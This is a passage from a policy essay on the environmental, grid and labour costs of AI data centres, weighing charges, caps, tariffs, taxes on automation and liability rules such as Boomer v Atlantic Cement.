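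Gas turbines at the data centre have the most local effects. American developers plan to burn gas on site because grid connections are slow. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), counts 47 gigawatts of such projects. The IEA found from satellite images that about a fifth had begun clearing land or building, and it expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, such a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

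Gas turbines running at a data centre are certain to produce noise and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, but how much reaches neighbours depends on the filters, the wind and the distance. In Memphis, the AI company xAI powered its Colossus data centre partly with gas turbines near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had poor air. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines there from the air in 2025. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) reviewed the literature and concluded that AI's environmental harms fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, while a few well-resourced companies get most of the benefits.

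Land use is equally certain once construction starts, though good totals are much harder to find. Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has a site of 2,250 acres, or about nine square kilometres. The power supply can take more land than the building. Supplying a 100-megawatt data centre's yearly electricity from solar panels in a sunny region would require about 400 megawatts of panels, covering roughly ten square kilometres. Neighbours who lose a view or a quiet road usually aren't compensated, although the landowner is paid for the land.

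### Do data centres raise household bills?

Higher electricity bills are probably the cost people mention most, but they are much less certain than the power use itself. A grid's customers share its large fixed costs, such as power lines. Suppose these come to $1 billion a year and customers buy 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. The 100-megawatt data centre then buys another 0.876 TWh a year.

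If the grid has spare capacity, the same $1 billion is spread over more electricity. The fixed cost falls to 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves about $80. If the utility has to spend another $150 million a year on lines and power stations, and charges everyone equally for them, the fixed cost rises to 10.6 cents and the household pays about $57 more. The household breaks even if the new spending is $88 million a year.

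Evidence from recent years mostly counts against the claim that data centres raise electricity prices. Kauf compared changes in electricity demand and prices between 2019 and 2024 across American states, EU countries and parts of Asia, and concluded that growing demand does not necessarily raise prices. In 2025, Berkeley Lab researchers found that real prices tended to fall in the American states where demand grew fastest over the same period. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of data centres, because states differ in other ways. California's utilities, for example, were paying heavily for wildfires.

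The strongest evidence that data centres do raise electricity costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to decide what it will pay power stations to be available in a future year. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction for 2025–26 without existing and expected data centres and found that they had raised the cost by $9.3 billion, from about $5.4 billion to $14.7 billion. This may overstate the lasting effect, since high prices are supposed to attract new power stations, but customers pay the higher cost in the meantime.

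These findings are compatible. The comparisons between states end in 2024, and AI-focused data centres increased their electricity use by 50% in 2025. PJM was also short of capacity, and the IEA too expects new demand to raise prices when capacity is short. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres were paying their share of costs, but estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. The effect on bills also depends on how regulators divide the cost of new equipment, and special tariffs for data centres can change that division.

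### Small per query, large in one place

The electricity and water used to answer AI prompts come from a few places, wherever the users are. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an IEA count of 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. On average, each is more than five times the size of a 100-megawatt centre. If all of them ran at full power, they would use about 440 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

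Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. Ritchie points out that the world's kettles or washing machines would also strain the grid if a handful of places had to power them all. Large AI data centres are often near cities, and Kauf found that 19 of the 21 under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

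Water use shows the same pattern. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used about 1.3 billion litres in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's supply. The billion daily prompts in the example need 95 million litres a year for cooling, or about five drops per prompt. If all that water came from one small town, residents might have to pay for a new well.

### Efficiency and rebound

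Developers reply, correctly, that AI is quickly becoming more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues report that the electricity used by a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. The IEA estimates that electricity use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than for any other energy technology in history.

Total electricity use has still risen, so a lower figure per prompt is not evidence of a lower total. If each task took a tenth of the electricity in 2025 and AI-focused data centres still used 50% more, they must have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind. Some of this increase is probably a *rebound effect*, in which a more efficient service becomes cheaper and people use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described one in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were helping to increase Britain's use of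 coal. But AI also attracted users by becoming more capable, and that growth might have happened without any gain in efficiency. Nobody has separated the two causes well.

Evidence from company emissions is mixed. Schön and colleagues cite Google's report that its emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft's report that its emissions had risen 29% since 2020. Google's emissions from electricity fell between 2023 and 2024 while its electricity use grew, but only after it subtracted its purchases of clean power.

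### Emissions that AI may avoid

AI can also save energy elsewhere, for instance by running factories or power grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. That saving would be nearly four times what all data centres are expected to use in 2030.

This is a strong reply if the savings happen, but the estimate assumes that companies overcome the barriers to using AI this way. The IEA's own survey found that energy companies lack the digital skills needed, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that energy sector reform is lagging well behind data centre construction. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which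 might cancel the whole saving.

It also matters which AI system saves the energy. A model that schedules production at a steelworks may save far more energy than it uses, but that doesn't offset the electricity used by a video generator that the steelworks never needed. Even a large saving in one country doesn't help people who live beside a gas turbine in another.

### Comparison with larger users

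Defenders of data centres also point out that other activities use far more energy, which is true worldwide. Ritchie puts AI's share of all energy, including fuel for transport and heating, below 0.2%, and expects data centres to cause only about 9% of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, cooling buildings and other spaces will drive 40% of the growth over the next decade in useful energy, meaning the energy that heats, cools or moves something. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, even after those emissions double.

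These comparisons are a good reason not to treat AI as the main cause of climate change, but they are less useful for deciding what to do about AI's growth. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% that year, while the world's rose by 3%. The comparisons also don't hold in every country. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 in the United States, where demand from other uses is growing slowly, and for more than half in Japan.

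## Can charges and limits handle costs that are sure to arise?

A government can charge for a harm if it can meter what causes it. To set the charge, it has to estimate how much damage each unit does, but not the odds of damage. The English economist Arthur Pigou made the case for such charges in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), using factory smoke as one example. A factory owner who pays for coal but not for the neighbours' extra laundry will burn too much coal, and a tax equal to the damage corrects this.

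### A $20 charge on data centres

Suppose that data centres in one region pay $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for electricity, which is what it costs to generate, and that generating each MWh also does $20 of harm to people near the power stations. The most valuable uses are worth almost $100 per MWh to the data centres, and further uses are worth less and less. If they use Q million MWh a year, the last MWh is worth 100 − Q dollars.

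Without a charge, the owners keep buying until the last MWh is worth only the $40 they pay for it. That happens when 100 − Q = 40, so they use 60 million MWh. With a $20 charge, they pay $60 per MWh and stop at 40 million.

| | No charge | $20 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 60 million MWh | 40 million MWh |
| Owners' gain, after all payments | $1.8 billion | $800 million |
| Government revenue | None | $800 million |
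| Harm to neighbours | $1.2 billion | $800 million |
| Net gain to society | $600 million | $800 million |

The charge removes a welfare loss of $200 million. The 20 million MWh that the owners give up were worth $50 each on average but cost $60 in power and harm, so society lost $10 on each. The owners end up $1 billion worse off, five times what society gains, which gives them a strong reason to oppose the charge.

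The neighbours still suffer $800 million of harm a year. On Pigou's reasoning that harm should continue, because the electricity is worth more than its cost and the damage combined. A charge therefore suits an accepted harm better than a safety threshold does. A threshold allows or forbids the whole activity, while a charge ends only the uses that aren't worth the harm, and the government doesn't need to identify them. In this example the revenue happens to equal the remaining harm, but the neighbours receive none of it unless the government decides to pay them.

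### Coase's reply

Ronald Coase objected in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that Pigou's followers had considered the harm that smoke, for example, does to a factory's neighbours, but not the harm that stopping it would do to the factory and its customers. He argued that if the two sides could bargain at no cost, they would reach the efficient result without a tax, whichever side had the legal right.

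If the data centres' owners have a right to cause the harm, the neighbours can pay them to cut their electricity use from 60 to 40 million MWh. The owners would lose $200 million by cutting back and the neighbours would avoid $400 million of harm, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. If the neighbours have a right to clean air instead, the owners can pay them for permission to use 40 million MWh. That electricity is worth $1.6 billion to the owners after they pay for the power, and using it does $800 million of harm, so any payment between those figures again leaves both better off.

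The data centres use 40 million MWh whichever side the law initially protects, but the neighbours are at least $1 billion better off if it protects them. Coase's argument is about efficiency and doesn't settle which side the law ought to protect.

Coase knew that bargaining is seldom free, and much of his essay is about the consequences. A company can negotiate with one farmer over a well, but not with a million households over smog, because each household would rather let the others pay, or would hold out for a better price. Coase didn't think a tax was always the answer in such cases, because officials also make mistakes. The people who suffer a harm may also be able to avoid it more cheaply than those who cause it. If the $20 of harm were all noise, and $100 million of double glazing would end it, the best policy would be to install the glazing and let the data centres use their 60 million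 MWh.

### Weitzman's rule

A government can also limit the quantity directly. In the example, a cap of 40 million MWh has the same effect on electricity use as the $20 charge. The choice between a charge and a cap matters when the government doesn't know how much the electricity is worth to the data centres, which is usually the case.

Suppose the electricity turns out to be worth either $10 per MWh more than expected or $10 less, with equal odds. Under the charge, the data centres will use 50 million MWh in the first case and 30 million in the second. Under the cap, they will use 40 million in both. If each MWh always does $20 of harm, 50 million and 30 million MWh are the right amounts. The cap wastes $50 million in each case, by blocking valuable computing in the first and allowing low-value uses in the second.

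Now suppose the local grid can safely carry 40 million MWh a year, and each MWh above that does $200 of harm instead of $20 because of blackouts. If the electricity is worth more than expected, the data centres will pay the charge and use 10 million MWh more than the grid can safely carry. The excess electricity is worth $250 million more than it costs to generate, but it does $2 billion of harm.

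| Average yearly loss from choosing badly | Harm stays at $20 | Harm jumps above 40 million MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $20 charge | None | $875 million |
| Cap of 40 million MWh | $50 million | $25 million |

Martin Weitzman gave the general rule in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). For straight-line costs and benefits, the advantage of a charge over a cap is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the government's error about the value of the electricity, c is how fast that value falls as use rises, and b is how fast the harm from each extra unit rises. In the steady case σ² is 100, c is 1 and b is 0, which gives the $50 million above. If the harm climbs more steeply than the value falls, the answer is negative and the cap is better.

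By this rule, a charge works better than a cap for carbon dioxide from a data centre's power supply, since one more tonne does about the same damage as the last. A cap works better for water from a small town's wells, because taking a little more does hardly any harm while the wells are full but a great deal once they start to run dry. With a fixed charge, data centres would also take the most water in hot weather, when each litre did the most harm.

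A government can use both a charge and a cap. In the example with blackouts, a $20 charge and a cap of 40 million MWh together avoid any loss, because the cap restrains the owners when the electricity is worth more than expected and the charge restrains them when it is worth less.

PJM, the grid operator whose auctions were the strongest evidence that data centres raise power costs, proposed something like a cap, under which it would curtail large users that had no matching new power stations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, rejected most of the plan, objecting that it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM came back in November with a proposal to study new power stations and new large users together in a one-year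 review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

A cap also needs a rule for dividing what is available. Grid operators have mostly handled requests in the order they arrive, so a speculative project can be ahead of a hospital in the queue. Travis Kavulla, a former Montana regulator, has proposed allocating power by efficiency and cost instead.

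### Who pays for the power lines

Most of the rules that American regulators adopted in 2025 and 2026 address a narrower cost than Pigou's smoke. They determine who pays for the lines and power stations that a data centre needs, a cost that utilities usually spread among their customers. In the example, such rules ensure that the data centres pay the full $40, but the price still excludes the $20 of harm to the neighbours.

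The main instrument is the large-load tariff, a separate schedule of prices and conditions for very large users of electricity. Michigan's regulator approved one for the utility Consumers Energy on the principle that "customers are responsible for the costs they impose on the system" (Michigan Public, 2025).

Virginia's version is stricter than most. In November 2025, the state's regulator created a class for users of 25 megawatts or more, according to Klaus and MacCarthy's *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (2026). These users must sign contracts of at least 14 years and put up collateral. They must also pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of their generation costs, even if they use no electricity.

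The minimum payments exist because a data centre may close, or never open, after the utility has built for it. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate that up to half of the large data centres announced for 2026 might not materialise. Suppose a utility spends $10 million a year on lines and $30 million a year on power stations for one customer, which leaves after five years. For the remaining nine years of the contract, the customer still owes $8.5 million a year for the lines and $18 million a year for the power stations, a total of $26.5 million a year. The other $13.5 million a year falls on everyone else unless the utility finds another buyer for the power.

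Other states have made different choices:

- In Minnesota, where state law makes very large customers pay the full costs they create, the regulator approved a tariff for Xcel Energy in May 2026. Fresh Energy's *Regulatory Update* gives its terms, which include contracts of at least 15 years and an 80% demand charge for leaving early.
- Oregon's tariff for large users requires them to pay for all the upgrades their projects need on the local distribution network. Utility Dive reports that it also links connection to emissions, which brings it closer to a Pigouvian charge than the others.
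- Wisconsin's regulators refused to let other customers carry a quarter of the construction cost of power plants for data centres. WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs* quotes a commissioner's worry that they would be paying for "something they may not need".
- Texas makes large users pay the up-front cost of connection, but its legislators rejected separate tariffs.

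The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) compared the available tools and called the new tariffs the "most potent" protection against paying for failed projects. The tariffs work less well for equipment that many customers share. If a data centre needs a substation next to it, it is clear who should pay. But if it also needs thicker cables 100 kilometres away, on a line that serves three cities, the regulator has to divide the cost by some formula.

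Federal regulators have gone less far. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users, and named cost shifting as one of the problems to fix. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders do not themselves change any tariff. Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades.

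### What the companies have promised

In March 2026, seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) accepted the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay for all the new delivery infrastructure their data centres require, whether or not they use the electricity. The Federal Register proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), calls these commitments national policy but contains no penalty for breaking them. More than 300 organisations have since signed.

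Congress has not turned the pledge into law. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the subject in September. The bill would make states consider a standard under which large users pay for grid upgrades, but no state would have to adopt it. Two weeks later it fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that the Senate Democratic leader called the bill "toothless" and wanted a mandatory rule instead.

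In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic promises to pay for every grid upgrade needed to connect its data centres. Where it hasn't brought enough new power online, it will also estimate how much its demand has raised other people's prices and cover the increase. This goes further than a tariff, but it applies in full only to data centres that Anthropic develops with partners for its own work. For capacity that it leases in existing data centres, it is "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices.

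| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tariffs in Virginia, Minnesota and Oregon | Binding on the large users they cover |
| Pennsylvania's model tariff | Guidance for utilities |
| FERC's June orders | Operators had to respond; no immediate change in prices |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Voluntary |
| House bill on the pledge | Not law, and would only require states to consider a standard |
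| Anthropic's commitment | Voluntary |

The pledge can still be useful, because a regulator who proposes a tough tariff can now cite the companies' own words. Klaus and MacCarthy see it mainly as political groundwork for state rules. (Four of the signatories donate to Brookings, which published Klaus and MacCarthy's article.) But households need to know what happens when a company misses a payment or disputes how much it owes, and only a tariff, a contract or a law can settle that, not a pledge.

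Price effects are the hardest part to put into a tariff. PJM's auction in July 2026 cleared at its price cap, $325 per megawatt of capacity per day, for a total of $16.4 billion. The market monitor told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of that. To the extent that this money is a higher price for power stations that would have run anyway, it is a pecuniary externality, like the old baker's lost income. It moves from households to the stations' owners. Pigou's argument gives little reason to charge data centres for such a transfer, so the case for making them cover it rests on fairness to households.

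### Taxes on robots and software

No meter records the jobs that AI takes, so economists have looked for something nearby to tax. They began with robots.

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed decades ago that a government which can set its other taxes freely should not tax the tools firms use, because that makes production less efficient. It should let firms produce as cheaply as they can and redistribute income afterwards. In "Should Robots Be Taxed?" (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles considered the case where the income tax can't distinguish between routine workers and everyone else. A tax on robots then helps routine workers indirectly, by keeping up demand for their work and therefore their wages. In the paper's model, the tax is worth having only while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupation, are still working. Once they retire, the best tax on robots is zero,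 since younger people can choose other careers.

"Robots, Trade, and Luddism" (Costinot and Werning, 2023) uses evidence on how robots changed American wages to estimate that such a tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. It also finds that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. A 3.7% tax on the $50 model that replaced the translator's $500 manual would be $1.85, which would raise some money but would not stop the publisher from switching.

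Robots mostly displaced factory workers on modest pay, whereas language models compete with programmers and lawyers. Protecting those salaries is hard to justify as a way to reduce inequality. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones. It concludes that this could happen soon, given how fast AI is improving.

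A simpler case for changing the tax system requires no new tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo showed in "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" (2020) that American taxes take more than 25% of the return to labour but, after the tax cuts of 2017, only about 5% of the return to equipment and software. If a firm can get a task done with $100 of labour or $110 of software, adding tax at those rates brings the cost to $125 for labour and $115.50 for software. The firm saves $9.50 by automating, even though society uses $10 more in resources to get the same work done. The obvious remedy is to bring the two rates closer together, for example by cutting payroll taxes, and the paper presents a special tax on automation as a fallback. Congress moved the other way in 2025, when it made permanent a rule that lets firms deduct the whole cost of most new equipment in the first year.

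### Taxing AI by the token

Recent proposals target AI more directly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists several, including taxes on AI chips and a "token tax" on the use of generative models. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of the token tax, compares it with the alternatives. A higher corporation tax is easy to audit but does not depend on how much AI a firm uses. A levy on layoffs caused by automation is tied to AI use but hard to audit, since an employer can give another reason for every dismissal. The paper rates a token tax well on both auditability and its link to AI use, and considers it less likely to hold back innovation than a tax on the underlying computation.

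Tokens are a poor measure of harm, though they are easy to count. Suppose the model uses a million tokens to draft and check the manual, and the tax is $10 per million. The publisher pays $10 and still saves $440. The tax would have to exceed $450 per million tokens to save the translator's contract, and a doctor who used a million tokens to check a diagnosis would pay the same amount. Pigou's charge works for electricity because a MWh from a given gas plant does much the same damage whatever the customer does with it. A low token tax is better understood as a way to raise revenue, perhaps for the people who lose work.

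*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more Pigouvian argument, by Falk and Tsoukalas. A firm that dismisses staff saves their wages, but those people then spend less at other firms, and the first firm ignores this loss when it decides. The argument is strongest when the economy is short of customers. In a boom, or if a central bank can restore spending by cutting interest rates, there is much less for a tax to correct.

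Anthropic has accepted the idea of new taxes but has not chosen a specific one. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments will need new sources of revenue if AI causes unprecedented unemployment. For milder cases, it proposes measures such as wage insurance, training grants and better unemployment benefits.

### Three objections

The oldest objection to taxing automation is that nobody can define what to tax, since spreadsheets and even better filing cabinets also replace clerks. South Korea avoided this problem in 2017 with the so-called first robot tax, which was actually a cut in an existing tax credit for investment in automation. Officials already had a legal list of qualifying equipment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Other governments with similar credits could copy it without defining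 a robot.

Lost productivity is a more serious worry. In the translator's case, the switch left society better off if she found other work and worse off if she didn't. A tax high enough to stop the switch would therefore help only if she wouldn't have found other work, and no tax office could tell whether she would. The optimal rates that economists have calculated are low partly because a tax on automation also prevents so much worthwhile automation.

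Firms can also avoid a charge by moving. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes robots and servers, which a government can tax where they operate, from the profits of owning a model, which can move anywhere. Taxing the customer's purchase helps, as governments already do when they charge value-added tax on foreign software, but an insurer can avoid that tax by moving its whole claims department to a country without it. A local charge on electricity can increase the damage if it leads a data centre to leave a region with gas plants for one with coal.

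### Where a charge is the wrong tool

Setting a charge requires an estimate of the damage in dollars. For electricity, the estimate can be rough, because charging $15 or $25 when the true damage is $20 is still better than charging nothing. Nobody has even a rough estimate of the damage from rivals developing AI faster.

The official also has to know whether the effect is a harm. EPRI, a research institute that works closely with power companies, concludes in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) that data centres modestly lowered American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. It estimates that doubling their capacity cut residential prices by about 4%. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase after a county got its first data centre. Wiser's *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail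 Electricity Prices* (2025) says the effect "could go either way".

If EPRI is right about those years, a charge for the average effect on bills would have been a subsidy. Regulators can avoid the dispute by charging for particular costs they can identify, such as a substation that serves one data centre. The cost of that substation is the same whatever happens to average prices.

Most opponents may also care about something other than bills. In a Gallup poll that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres. Half of those opponents mentioned the effect on resources, while only 15% mentioned electricity costs. Even a perfect tariff would not resolve the complaints about resources.

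It also seems wrong to sell permission to cause some losses. The philosopher Michael Sandel argued in 1997 that letting countries buy the right to pollute turns a fine, which expresses disapproval, into a fee, which is just another cost of doing business. There is some evidence that people do treat fines as fees. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have taken the fine as the price of an extra service, though it was small and a larger one might have worked.

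Sandel's objection is weak for carbon dioxide, where a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it and the aim is to reduce total emissions. It is much stronger for a gas turbine beside a row of houses. A company that gains $30 from each MWh will pay a $20 charge on it and keep the turbine running, and the families next door will breathe the same air as before. American law already treats this kind of harm differently, since the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set national air-quality standards at a level that protects health, without considering what it costs industry to meet them.

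## Who should pay the people who bear the cost?

A charge on a gas turbine makes its owner pay, but the money goes to the government. The families next door get a share only if a law gives them a claim of their own. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) called such a claim an *entitlement* and argued that the law has to decide both who holds it and how to protect it.

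### Consent, payment or no sale

Calabresi and Melamed described three kinds of protection.

- **Property rule.** Nobody can take the entitlement without the holder's agreement. If the families have a right to quiet, the data centre has to buy their consent before it starts the turbine, and they can refuse any price.
- **Liability rule.** The data centre can start the turbine without asking, but it has to pay the families what a court or agency decides their loss is worth.
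- **Inalienability.** The law forbids the sale even if both sides want it. Nobody can sell themselves into slavery, for example.

The law can protect the same entitlement differently depending on who wants it. A private buyer needs the owner's consent to buy a house, but a government that wants to build a road can force a sale at a price it sets.

Bargaining is difficult when many people have to agree, as Coase recognised, so asking first can fail even though it sounds fairest. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a town wants to turn 1,000 privately owned plots into a park. Each owner values a plot at $8,000, and each of the town's 100,000 residents would pay $100 for the park. The park is worth $10 million to the residents and the plots are worth $8 million to their owners, so everyone could gain from a sale. But each owner has a reason to hold out for part of the $2 million surplus, and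 if the owners together demand more than $10 million, the town gets no park. Residents also have a reason to understate how much they want the park, so that others will pay for it. A government can avoid both problems by setting the price of the plots and taxing the residents.

The official price may be wrong, though. An owner who asks for $12,000 may be bluffing or may love the place, and officials can't tell which. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that a liability rule is appealing because people who value an entitlement more than its holder does can take it and pay damages without negotiating first. That is efficient only if the damages are high enough. If a data centre's operator willingly pays families $5,000 each, that doesn't show that the quiet is worth less than $5,000 to each family.

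Calabresi and Melamed thought banning a sale could be best when it would harm so many other people that no buyer could afford to compensate them all, or when nobody could put an acceptable price on the harm. Later scholars have challenged other parts of their scheme, and according to *Optional Law in Property*, many deny that property rules are more efficient, even when bargaining is cheap.

Asking first would suit a data centre's dispute with four farms over water, but payment afterwards or a ban would be more practical for smog that spreads over a whole region. The translator is in a weaker position than the farmers or the people who breathe the smog because she has no legal entitlement to keep her client. None of the three rules can protect her unless lawmakers create such an entitlement.

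### Boomer's $185,000

In 1970, New York's highest court had to decide whether a cement plant needed its neighbours' consent to keep harming them or could pay them instead. The Atlantic Cement Company had opened the large plant south of Albany in 1962, and neighbours sued over the dirt, smoke and vibration. The trial court found that the plant was a *nuisance*, meaning it unreasonably interfered with the neighbours' use of their land. New York courts had long stopped nuisances that did substantial damage, whatever the cost to the business. They once ordered a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to stop polluting a stream because it harmed one farmer, whose loss was small.

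In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, Bergan (1970) wrote for the majority and declined to close the plant. The company had invested more than $45 million in it and employed over 300 people there. The trial court had put the permanent damage to all the plaintiffs at $185,000, about 0.4% of the investment. Bergan ordered the company to stop, but the order would lapse once the company paid the neighbours for all past and future damage. He considered giving the company 18 months to solve the dust problem, but rejected the idea because no cement maker had a solution and one company couldn't control how fast the industry found one.

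Judge Jasen dissented, accusing the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". The plant already had the most modern dust controls available, and when it opened, the company knew who lived nearby and what would probably happen to them. It had accepted the harm as a consequence of making cement. Jasen added that governments can take land for public use, but this company was polluting its neighbours' land for private profit. *Judicially Licensed Pollution*, a law review comment on the case, makes the same complaint in its subtitle.

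The judges also disagreed about incentives. Bergan expected the prospect of damages to encourage research into cleaner methods, while Jasen thought that a company would have no reason to improve once it had paid. Both could be right, because a single payment gives a company a reason to cut pollution only until it pays. Suppose a filter costs $10,000 and prevents $15,000 of harm each year. A company that owes damages every year will buy the filter, but one that has already paid for all future harm will not. The trial court had originally let the neighbours sue again whenever there was new damage, which would have preserved the incentive but led to repeated lawsuits.

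The damages were much larger than the $185,000 first estimated for all the neighbours. In the later decision, *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co*, Dunne (1972) reported that the company had spent $1.6 million on cleaner fuel, water sprays and better dust collectors, and that all the neighbours but one family, the Kinleys, had settled. He valued the Kinleys' dairy farm at $265,000 without the nuisance and $125,000 with it, and awarded them $175,000 after also considering the damage since 1962.

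Nobody could say objectively what the farm was worth. Experts' estimates of its value without the nuisance ranged from $140,000 to $420,500, and one of the company's appraisers agreed that 10 or 15 colleagues would give 10 or 15 different opinions. Oscar Boomer, who dealt in used car parts on about eight acres, wanted $350,000 because he had two young sons who might take over the business. Dunne thought such prices highly speculative. If a property rule had protected Boomer's land, he could have insisted on his price, whatever his reasons.

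### When careful companies pay nothing

Most people who sue over an injury have to prove *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm, then a person who skips the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

When a harm is certain, its probability, P, is 1, so a company is negligent only if the precaution costs less than the harm. Suppose a data centre's wells cost four farms $200,000 a year in deeper drilling and lost crops. Air cooling would prevent this but would cost the company another $300,000 a year. Because air cooling would cost more than the harm, the company could reasonably keep its water cooling. It wouldn't be negligent, so the farmers would get nothing.

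Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

| Extra cost of air cooling | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 a year | Keeps water cooling and pays nothing | Keeps water cooling and pays the farmers $200,000 a year |
| $150,000 a year | Switches to air | Switches to air |

The company chooses the same cooling system under either rule, but strict liability compensates the farmers when the harm isn't worth preventing. It can also change whether the data centre opens at all, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980). If the site earns a profit of only $100,000 a year with water cooling and does $200,000 of harm to the farmers, the company will still open it under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability, because it would have to pay the farmers more than it earns.

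Courts already make some people pay for harm they were right to cause. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota court thought the crew had acted prudently, since the ship might otherwise have been lost. But it made the ship's owner pay for the damage because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

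Nuisance law can work the same way. The Restatement (Second) of Torts counts an intentional interference as unreasonable if the harm is serious and the business could afford to compensate everyone similarly affected. Under that test, the farmers could win even if the data centre did far more good than harm. Not every state follows it, and groundwater rules vary by state. In Texas, landowners can generally pump groundwater from their own land without paying neighbours whose wells run dry.

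Neither strict liability nor nuisance would help the translator, because losing a customer to a competitor is still not a legal injury, just as it was not for the Gloucester schoolmasters. If laboratories' haste led to an accident, the victims would have a legal injury, but they could sue only the company whose model caused the accident. They could hardly prove that another company's release, months earlier, was also to blame.

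### Why liability insurance doesn't help

Drivers and doctors buy insurance so that their victims get paid, but similar insurance may not cover harms that an AI company knowingly accepts. The standard American liability policy for businesses covers damage only from an "occurrence", which it defines as an accident, including repeated exposure to harmful conditions. It also excludes injury or damage that the policyholder "expected or intended". If a company's own engineers report that its wells will dry out four farms, and it pumps anyway, an insurer has two grounds for refusing to pay.

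A policy without these limits would be pointless. If a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the owner can pay a premium of about $300, plus the insurer's expenses, to avoid a ruinous loss. If a company is certain to owe farmers $200,000 this year, its premium would be $200,000 plus expenses, so it would do better to pay the farmers directly.

A delivery company that can predict ten injuries a year can still insure against them, because each collision is an accident. Courts disagree about how likely a particular injury has to be before a policyholder "expected" it.

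Each worker faces only a chance of displacement, so workers could in principle insure themselves against it. Private insurers don't offer such policies, partly because the people most worried about their jobs would be the most eager to buy them, and partly because many claims could arrive at once, as they do after a flood. A government can deal with both problems by making everyone join and by borrowing in bad years.

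### Trade assistance and wage insurance

The United States has tried compensating workers harmed by a policy that benefits the country as a whole. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade could get training, income support and help with moving or finding work. Congress let the program's authority to admit new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

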